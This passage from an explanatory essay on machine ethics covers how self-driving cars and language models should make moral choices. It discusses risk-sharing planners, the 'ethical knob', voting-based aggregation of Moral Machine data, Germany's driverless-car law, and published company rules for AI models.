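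The table, like a survey about whom to hit, leaves out the option of driving more slowly to prevent emergencies. Nyholm reports that the novelist Dorothy Allison refused to say whether a single lifeboat should go to five people or to one. She thought the proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood agrees, and says the real moral issue in many trolley cases is how anyone allowed the situation to arise. If the company slowed its cars enough to halve the number of emergencies, braking alone would lead to 26 deaths, fewer than swerving at the old speed. Journeys would take longer, and the company would still need a policy for the remaining emergencies.

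### Sharing out risk in ordinary traffic

Self-driving cars distribute risk among road users even in ordinary driving. When a car passes a cyclist, leaving the cyclist more room can mean leaving less for oncoming traffic. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, call this a continuous trolley problem and argue that simple rules such as "hitting the brakes" don't avoid it. Himmelreich, writing for a general audience, calls extreme situations a distraction. He thinks everyday questions, such as how cars should behave at crosswalks, are harder because they affect everyone in a city.

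Developers have to answer these questions whether or not they think of them as moral. Wang notes that much of the engineering research on driving planners studies how sensitive the planners are to their weights and looks for ranges that work reliably across driving conditions. A weight within such a range can still give a cyclist too little protection.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tested what happens when a planner takes other people's risk into account. They defined risk as the expected severity of a collision and noted that it can differ for the two parties. If a car hits a cyclist, the cyclist will probably suffer more. The researchers compared an egoistic planner, which considers only the risk to the car, with an altruistic planner, which considers only the risk to others, and a collective planner, which uses the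 average of the two:

collective risk = (risk to the car + risk to others) / 2.

The simulations covered 683 traffic scenes, most at T-junctions and the rest involving merging or highway driving. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall results because it put the car in so much danger.

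Tolksdorf and colleagues say that accepting slightly more risk for other people's benefit is consistent with how humans drive. If so, ordinary considerate driving may be a better human standard than answers about imaginary crashes. People do it every day, without having to rank one stranger's life against another's. However, the other vehicles in the simulation followed fixed paths and couldn't react to the car. The formula also gives a passenger's risk the same weight as a cyclist's. That is a moral choice, and simulating its effects can't show that it is right.

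Some planners combine several moral principles. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes one that scores possible paths by total risk, protection of the worst-off, equal treatment, responsibility for the danger and a limit on the risk to any one person. Regional guidelines determine how much each factor counts.

These principles can conflict. In the invented example, swerving reduces total risk and helps the worst-off person, whose chance of dying falls from 0.50% to 0.20%. But if that person stepped out carelessly, the principle of responsibility favours braking, since the people on the pavement did nothing wrong. The planner's score depends on the weight given to each principle, which a survey of drivers or pedestrians might reasonably inform. The survey would have to cover risks and roles, which the Moral Machine's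 scenarios of certain death don't.

### Staying within a permissible range

A middle position would use human judgment to limit what machines may choose, without letting it decide every case. Where several choices are permissible, a machine could choose differently from the majority, but it would have to meet four requirements.

- It stays within the range of permissible choices.
- It doesn't decide on forbidden grounds, such as race.
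- It treats relevantly similar cases alike.
- Its developer discloses the rule it follows, or at least how it behaves in tests.

The invented company could begin by ruling out dominated policies. A policy is dominated if an alternative is better for at least one person and no worse for anyone else. Suppose swerving without braking would kill 30 people in the road, 15 passengers and 12 people on the pavement. Braking and swerving is better for all three groups, so nobody has a reason to prefer swerving without braking.

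That step isn't enough on its own. Braking alone kills two passengers, so it would not dominate a policy that killed one passenger and 100 people outside the car. Yet hardly anyone would think it permissible to cause 50 extra deaths to save one customer. Limits on such trades have to come from moral judgment, and broad agreement among people is most useful for setting them. Braking alone and braking with a swerve would probably both remain acceptable, since thoughtful people could defend either.

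Under the ban on forbidden grounds, the company could not swerve for women unless it also swerved for men. When Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option, almost everyone chose it over a preference for either sex. The evidence on age is mixed, so a ban on age preferences would be harder to justify by public agreement alone.

An advantage of requiring consistency is that it can be tested without an answer key. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answers when Oh and Demberg changed only the format, and we can tell that it shouldn't have without knowing whom a car should spare. LaCroix's objection therefore doesn't apply to this kind of test. But a machine can be consistently wrong, so consistency can't replace the other requirements.

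A developer can easily disclose a rule such as "brake and stay in the lane." Disclosure is harder for a language model because its developer may never have written a rule about trolleys. The developer could still publish how often the model recommends each option and how much its answers vary with the wording of the dilemma. People could then dispute the pattern even if nobody could fully explain it.

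### Who draws the boundaries?

The main difficulty with this position is that people also disagree about what is permissible. The views from earlier in the debate differ on which choices are permissible even in the standard switch case.

| View | Turning the trolley | Leaving the switch alone |
|---|---|---|
| Simple consequentialism | Required | Forbidden |
| Double effect, on its usual reading | Permissible | Permissible |
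| Thomson in 1985 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Thomson in 2008 | Forbidden | Required |

If the range contains only what every view allows, it is empty, and no choice the machine makes is acceptable. If it contains whatever at least one view allows, it includes both options here, but also pushing the man off the footbridge, because simple consequentialism requires that. So somebody has to decide which views count, or how much support an option needs.

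A defender can answer that people often tolerate choices they disagree with. Someone who thinks it wrong to turn the trolley might still accept that a company may sell a machine that turns it, just as she accepts laws she would have voted against. The question is then what people may build, and the answer can differ from what a bystander may do. But tolerance has limits, and it might be especially hard for the person the machine would sacrifice. In Chen and Xie's survey, more than a third of the participants who judged the engineers said they should not be permitted to program the robot to sacrifice the one miner.

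Even so, people often disagree less about the boundaries than about the best answer. People who can't agree whether a car should swerve can still agree that its choice shouldn't depend on the pedestrian's sex, and that it shouldn't kill dozens of strangers to save one passenger. In discussing debunking arguments, Dale and Saad make the related point that if our values are only slightly inaccurate, a machine that follows them may miss the ideal but still stay within tolerable limits. That kind of error is easier to accept when the standard is a range of acceptable choices rather than a single answer, as long as people can revise the limits when they find a mistake.

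Another problem, which LaCroix and Luccioni point out, is that customers may not want a car that could sacrifice them, even if that is the most ethical thing for it to do. In the invented example, braking alone kills two passengers a year and swerving kills ten, so a company that wants to attract customers has a reason to choose braking alone, even though it causes 14 more deaths overall. Both policies could fall within the permissible range, and the company could disclose its choice and apply it consistently. It would then meet all four requirements, but the people in the road would have had no say in the decision.

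## Who should decide how machines choose?

No group has a convincing claim to decide alone. A driverless car's choice may kill its owner or a pedestrian who never bought one. A public vote can give both a say, but it can also let a majority put a minority at risk. A government can hold every carmaker to one rule, even when many citizens think the rule is wrong. If nobody else decides, the company does, because its machine will have to act one way or another.

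| Who decides | Best argument | Example | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Their own lives are at stake, and they can answer for the choice | An "ethical knob" in the car (a proposal) | Everyone outside the car has no say |
| The public, by vote | Everyone's view can count equally | Sharing out donated food in Pittsburgh | Majorities can be unfair, and votes can go round in circles |
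| The state | One rule can protect everybody, and voters can change it | Germany's 2021 law on driverless cars | The rule may impose a disputed moral view, or put people off safer cars |
| Companies | They build the machines and have to choose something | Published rules for language models | Nobody outside the company chose them |

### The car that other people should buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans in six online surveys what driverless cars should do and which ones they would buy. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save one pedestrian, and rose with the number of lives saved.

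The participants were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, they imagined riding with another person, in some versions a family member. On a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it would always protect them and 19 if it would sacrifice them both to save more people. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

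Bonnefon and colleagues call this a *social dilemma*, a situation in which everyone is tempted to leave the sacrifice to others, even though all would be better off if nobody did. Governments often deal with social dilemmas by requiring people to cooperate, as some do with vaccination. But most participants opposed a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers to save a greater number of people. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

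A law that makes each driverless car slightly safer for the public could therefore lead to more deaths by keeping people in ordinary cars. Suppose 1,000 people a year would die on a country's roads if everyone drove, and 100 if everyone used driverless cars. This 90% reduction is the most optimistic estimate that Bonnefon and colleagues cite. Suppose also that the law would reduce the 100 deaths to 90.

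1. Without the law, 60% of people switch to driverless cars, and 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 100 = 460 people die.
2. With the law, only 20% switch, and 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 90 = 818 people die.
3. For the law to save lives overall, at least 59.4% of people would still have to switch. It could afford to put off only about one buyer in a hundred.

In this example, the law does so badly because few of the deaths occur in emergencies with a choice of victims. If more did, the law could deter more buyers and still save lives.

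The surveys can't show how many buyers a real law would put off. The participants were online workers who earned 25 cents each, and in 2015 none of them could have bought a driverless car. They also answered just after imagining their own deaths, which people shopping for a car are unlikely to be asked to do. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap between 59 and 21 reflects opinion at the start of a new public debate and may not last.

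### A knob for the passenger

If people dislike having a sacrifice forced on them, one answer is to let them choose. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a car with a control that has three main positions. The altruistic position always puts other people first, the egoistic position always puts the passengers first, and the impartial position counts every life equally and minimises deaths.

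Their best argument comes from the law. Suppose a human driver who did nothing to cause the danger must either hit several pedestrians or swerve and die. Contissa and colleagues think the law may excuse her for driving on, because many legal systems recognise a defence of *necessity* for people who protect themselves from serious and immediate danger. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, so he probably can't use this defence. He would also be choosing to kill many people rather than one. The knob lets somebody whose own life is at stake make the choice instead. She might still have to pay compensation, and her insurer could charge more for an egoistic setting.

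The knob doesn't matter when the passenger is safe either way, for example when a car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by. A human driver might be excused for not swerving, on the view that letting people die is less bad than killing. Contissa and colleagues think this excuse doesn't apply when someone sets the car's behaviour in advance, so they would have the car minimise deaths.

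They also describe a knob that turns smoothly, because real emergencies involve probabilities. The knob gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets the rest. The car multiplies each weight by the chance that the person dies and chooses the option with the smaller result. Suppose the passenger's weight is 0.6 and a pedestrian's is 0.4. A 50% risk to the passenger from swerving counts as 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and a 90% risk to the pedestrian from driving on counts as 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. The table applies the same calculation to other settings and risks.

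| Risk to passenger if the car swerves | Risk to pedestrian if it drives on | Passenger's weight 0.5 | Passenger's weight 0.6 | Passenger's weight 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | Swerves | Swerves | Drives on |
| 50% | 70% | Swerves | Drives on | Drives on |
| 10% | 100% | Swerves | Swerves | Drives on |

In the bottom right-hand corner, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a one-in-ten risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any court should accept this, and say that each legal system must decide how much selfishness to allow. If a knob allows an illegal setting, the manufacturer would be liable too. So even under this proposal, the state has to decide how far the knob can turn.

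Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, objects to the knob even within such limits. He argues that most owners would choose selfishly and so would use other people merely as means. The first claim fits the survey evidence. The second is weaker, because a pedestrian's death usually does nothing to save the passenger, who would be just as safe if the road were empty. The death is a side effect, like that of the workman on the side track. The pedestrian has a simpler complaint, that someone else chose how much his life would count.

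### One setting for everyone

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that owners themselves would be better off without the choice. They use the *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if they all act selfishly than if nobody does. The invented figures below are an owner's yearly risk of dying in traffic, in deaths per million.

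| Owner's own car | If other cars minimise harm | If other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises harm | 10 | 16 |
| Protects its passengers | 8 | 14 |

Whatever other people do, an owner reduces her risk by 2 if she chooses the selfish setting. But if everyone chooses it, everyone faces a risk of 14 instead of 10. Changing only her own car would then raise her risk to 16. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should require one setting in all cars. That setting would follow a rule that Bracanović quotes: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

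The argument works only if most people's risks follow the pattern in the table. Someone who always drives alone might not benefit, because a car that minimises deaths would tend to spare a full car or a group of pedestrians at her expense. She could reasonably ask why she should accept a higher risk so that people who travel in groups face a lower one.

Bracanović, like Germany's Ethics Commission, calls a compulsory setting paternalistic because the state would make a life-or-death decision on the owner's behalf. That is fair if the state's only aim is the owner's safety. But the rule also protects pedestrians from the owner, as laws against dangerous driving do, and those laws are not usually called paternalistic.

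Bracanović also argues that even utilitarians should worry about the side effects of cars that might sacrifice their passengers. He compares these cars to John Harris's "survival lottery", a thought experiment in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs. The lottery would save more people than it killed, but everyone would live in fear of being picked. Bracanović thinks the cars would cause similar distress. The low interest in buying them gives his worry some support, although people already accept a risk of death whenever they travel by road.

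His own solution is a car with no rule for choosing between lives, which would avoid obvious wrongs such as sparing people by age or sex. But its makers must still choose a policy for whether it brakes, swerves or does both, and who ends up in its path will depend on that policy.

### Turning 18 million answers into a rule

Perhaps everyone who might be in the car's path should have a vote. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a four-step system that does this with data from the Moral Machine website.

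1. **Collect choices.** The researchers used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. They described every outcome with 23 numbers, including how many women, children or dogs would die and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.
2. **Learn each voter's preferences.** For every voter, the system estimates how much weight she gives each number. An outcome's score is the sum of the 23 numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The further one outcome's score is above another's, the more likely she is to choose it.
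3. **Combine the voters.** The system averages each weight across all the voters, which gives a single set of 23 weights. It does this beforehand because a car has no time to consult 1.3 million models in an emergency.
4. **Apply the result.** The car scores its options with the average weights and takes the best one. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for cases where the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

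Different voting methods can pick different winners from the same ballots, so somebody would normally have to choose a method. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this problem disappears in their model. Once the weights are averaged, any method will accept the option with the highest score if it meets two mild conditions: it must treat all options alike, and it must never make an option lose because voters ranked that option higher.

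They then checked how much the averaging distorted the result. The average weights produced the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. These figures only compare the shortcut with the full calculation. They don't measure how well the individual models match what people really think, and about 14 answers is very few for estimating 23 weights. In a test on simulated voters with only ten weights each, the learned models identified the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92.4% after 100.

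An invented example shows how the averaging can go wrong. Three people vote on outcomes A and B. The first two each score A one point higher than B, which in this model means each would choose A 84% of the time. The third scores B three points higher than A and would choose B 99.9% of the time.

- If each person has one vote, A will probably win by two to one.
- The average advantage of A is (1 + 1 − 3) / 3 = −0.33, so the system picks B.

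The third voter wins because her preference is more extreme. If the other two guessed this, they could exaggerate by answering as if they scored A two points higher. The average would then be (2 + 2 − 3) / 3 = +0.33, and A would win. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends the method, reports that very few voting rules prevent people from gaining by lying about their preferences or voting several times. Such manipulation would be a serious problem if an open website's results controlled real cars.

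The designers also decide which facts the vote can take into account. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their 23 numbers include gender and profession, which perhaps shouldn't influence who lives, and leave out the probability and severity of harm, which probably should. A voter who thinks gender is irrelevant can try to ignore it, but other people's answers may still give it weight in the final system.

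Voting has worked better on a smaller scale. Some of the same researchers helped 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, decide which of several hundred organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many compared up to 100 pairs, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. Unlike most visitors to the Moral Machine, they knew the work and were affected by the results. It also helps that a bad decision about food can usually be corrected the following week.

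Researchers have proposed a more limited role for public opinion in kidney exchanges, which match donors with patients. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a study in which Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to compare eight types of patient and turned the answers into weights. Their matching program first finds every way of matching the largest possible number of patients, and uses the weights only to break ties. Noothigattu and colleagues object that the weights depend on how many people prefer a patient rather than how strongly they prefer him. If 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, the young patient's weight is nine times as large, even if none of them thinks his life is worth nine times as much.

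### When a majority goes round in a circle

Even honest, well-informed voters may have no collective preference. Suppose a car can brake in its lane, endangering a person in the road, swerve onto the pavement, endangering a bystander, or steer into a wall, endangering its passenger. Three groups of equal size rank these options.

| Group | Its reasoning | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
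| 1 | Protect the passenger, and otherwise leave the danger where it is | Brake | Pavement | Wall |
| 2 | Minimise expected deaths, which are lowest on the pavement and highest in the road | Pavement | Wall | Brake |
| 3 | The passenger accepted the risk, and the bystander had nothing to do with it | Wall | Brake | Pavement |

1. Groups 1 and 3 prefer braking to the pavement, so braking wins by two to one.
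2. Groups 1 and 2 prefer the pavement to the wall, so the pavement wins by two to one.
3. Groups 2 and 3 prefer the wall to braking, so the wall wins by two to one.

Each group's ranking makes sense, but a majority prefers braking to the pavement, the pavement to the wall, and the wall to braking. Whichever option the car takes, two-thirds of the voters would have preferred the same alternative.

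The result then depends on the order of the votes, so an official who knows the rankings can get any of the three results by choosing the order. If people first choose between braking and the pavement, braking wins but then loses to the wall. If they start with the pavement and the wall, the pavement wins but then loses to braking. If they start with the wall and braking, the wall wins but then loses to the pavement.

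A system that gives every option a score can't produce such a circle, because scores always put the options in order. But scoring hides the circle without resolving it. If each group gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, all three options get three points. A slight change in how strongly one group answered would then break the tie for everyone, even though no group had changed its ranking.

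### What Germany wrote into law

Elected governments already make contested decisions for people who disagree, and citizens can vote them out. Germany was the first to act on driverless cars, when an ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry published 20 rules in 2017. One rule forbids distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, and bars people who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved. But under the same rule, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."

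People have interpreted the commission's rule in opposite ways. According to the blog econlife, the German answer to the trolley problem is that a car should minimise harm by killing one person. Bracanović quotes the commission's report as rejecting the idea that it is permissible "to sacrifice one person in order to save several others." The two parts of the rule are consistent if a car may follow a general policy that lowers everyone's risk but may not single out one person to die for the rest. The commission's members didn't fully agree on where to draw this line and called for more research.

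At the invented company with ten million trips a year, braking and swerving led to 38 deaths a year, and braking alone led to 52. But swerving killed eight people on the pavement who would otherwise have been in no danger. Because these people were not involved, the German rule would probably require the company to brake alone and accept 14 more deaths a year. Foot might have approved, since she thought the duty not to injure people was stricter than the duty to help them, but a simple consequentialist would call it a bad law.

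The ban on personal features also makes it harder to reduce injuries. As econlife points out, two people who are equally likely to die in a collision may not be injured equally badly if they survive. An old man may recover less well than a child from the same impact. A car that ignored this difference to avoid treating people differently by age would sometimes cause the worse injury.

Germany's law on driverless cars, which came into force in July 2021, requires a system for avoiding accidents that puts human life above everything else the law protects, such as property. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The law has no rule about numbers, so it doesn't settle whether a car may endanger one person to save five. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) therefore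 writes of the law's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas, though he credits Germany with leading the world in regulating driverless cars.

Parliament therefore put the most widely supported part into law and left the hardest question to manufacturers and the courts. This is defensible when people are divided, but manufacturers have to guess what a court will accept, and the public may not learn the answer until someone has died.

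In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission instead treated dilemmas as part of the wider question of how cars should distribute risk. It recommended attention to especially vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians. This approach covers ordinary driving as well as emergencies. But the group's recommendations are not binding, and they leave open how much extra risk a passenger should bear to protect a cyclist.

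Bracanović denies that democratic approval would settle the matter, because a majority can be wrong about a moral question, as it can about capital punishment. He is correct that a vote can't make an act morally right. But a parliament can still argue that people who share the same roads need one rule, and that a public procedure open to later correction is an acceptable way to choose it, without claiming that the rule is the moral truth.

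### Rules written by companies

Where no law specifies how a machine should choose, the company that makes it decides. A carmaker that wants to sell cars has an obvious reason to favour passengers, and Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to make carmakers do so. Companies that make language models have a different problem, since their users hold opposing views on moral questions.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and uses it to train its Claude models. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, was the main author of the January 2026 version. It says Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. OpenAI's staff wrote its Model Spec, which says the company's models should take an objective point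 of view by default and present the significant positions fairly.

This approach suits a student who wants to understand the trolley problem. It is less useful to a doctor deciding which patient should get a kidney, and it cannot be used to control a self-driving car. Even a balanced answer involves moral judgment, because somebody has to decide which questions count as contested. A company would be taking a side if it treated euthanasia as settled, but presenting slavery as an open question would be a serious mistake.

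Both companies have asked the public for help. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests and was about as capable as one trained on the company's version. Anthropic later added a principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

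In 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people from several countries, who mostly agreed with it. The company changed some passages where they disagreed but did not adopt every proposal.

These exercises had modest effects, and the companies kept the final say. The 2023 exercise also left out proposals that lacked broad support across the groups of voters. That is a sensible way to write rules that most people can accept, but it can't show how a company should decide the questions that divide people most.

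In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that better engineering could not solve this problem. He borrows an idea from economics, the *principal–agent problem*, which arises when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) who may not do it as the principal wants. A machine has many principals, including the company, its customers, regulators and people who never chose to deal with it. It can do what the company wants and still fail the others, as the invented company's cars would if the company chose braking alone to please its customers. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned *enough*, for whom, and what must be given up to get there, and he treats this as a question of governance.

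### A reason for the person who disagrees

Suppose a car swerves to save five people and kills a woman on the pavement. Her husband thinks the car should never have swerved. Whoever made the rule the car followed owes him a reason to accept it. They could show either that the process they used to choose the rule makes it likely to be right, or that the process gave them the authority to choose even if they were wrong.

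According to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a summary from their research group, MINT, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three leading methods of AI value alignment: crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles guides a model's training. They argue that none of the three provides enough justification or political legitimacy for controversial outputs when people reasonably disagree.

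The husband's case shows why this is a strong objection. If the company says that most visitors to a website would have swerved, he can reply that they may be wrong and that he never agreed to let them decide. If it cites people who rated the system's answers, he can ask who picked them. If it cites a constitution, he can reply that the company's employees wrote it. Adding more voters or raters would make the company more certain about what people prefer, but it wouldn't give those people authority over him.

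In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, starts from the same disagreement but is more hopeful. He thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could each accept, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found the true theory, he argues, couldn't expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into powerful technology would mean imposing it on them.

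Gabriel takes two of his proposals from the American philosopher John Rawls. The first is an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. The German ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics could win this kind of support. A Christian might defend it because all souls have equal worth, a Kantian because every person has dignity, and a utilitarian because ranking people would cause fear and resentment.

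One reply, suggested by Schuster and Kilov's argument, is that consensus tends to be missing just where an output becomes controversial. In the switch case, for example, both sides can appeal to the right to life. Gabriel concedes that rights against being harmed have wide support but don't guide every choice, while rights to receive help give more guidance but have less support. He also cites a review of 84 sets of AI principles, which agreed on words such as "fairness" but differed on what they meant. Companies and other private bodies had written the largest share of these sets, and Africa and South America were poorly represented.

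His second proposal deals with cases where people don't already agree. He asks which principles they would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. No one could then favour a rule because it suited them as a car owner or a pedestrian. But people can disagree even behind the veil, as an example from Contissa and colleagues shows. A car can drive on, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by.

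- The philosopher Derek Leben, who also draws on Rawls, would have a car make things as good as possible for whoever is worst off. The highest risk that anyone faces is 90% if it drives on and 60% if it swerves, so it should swerve.
- Contissa and colleagues imagine someone who has an equal chance of being any of the four. Her risk is 0.9 / 4 = 22.5% if the car drives on and (3 × 0.6) / 4 = 45% if it swerves, so she would want it to drive on.

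The second calculation is more persuasive for someone who cares only about her own survival, since swerving doubles her chance of dying. But the husband could reject that reasoning. His wife was never equally likely to be any of the people involved, because she was walking on the pavement. The veil removes her knowledge of where she was, and he thinks her location is what matters.

Gabriel could answer that Schuster and Kilov ask too much if they want every dissenter to have a reason to accept every output. People who lose an election may accept the result because they think the procedure was fair, and the husband might accept a traffic rule in the same way. That is a good answer when there is a fair procedure, but it doesn't help a company whose users took no part in writing its rules. It supports a law better, because the husband can vote, lobby and go to court to change it. Schuster and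 Kilov's criticism is about three ways of training AI systems, so it doesn't by itself count against legislation.

But a German law can govern cars only on German roads, while one company's language model may answer questions in countries with very different laws. Gabriel gives this as a reason to look for principles with worldwide support, though he accepts that it may be too early to speak of such a consensus. Until there is one, a chatbot can often avoid imposing a disputed answer by explaining the main positions and leaving the choice to the user. A carmaker, however, has to choose for the woman on the pavement, and her husband's best protection is a rule he could have read and opposed before the accident.
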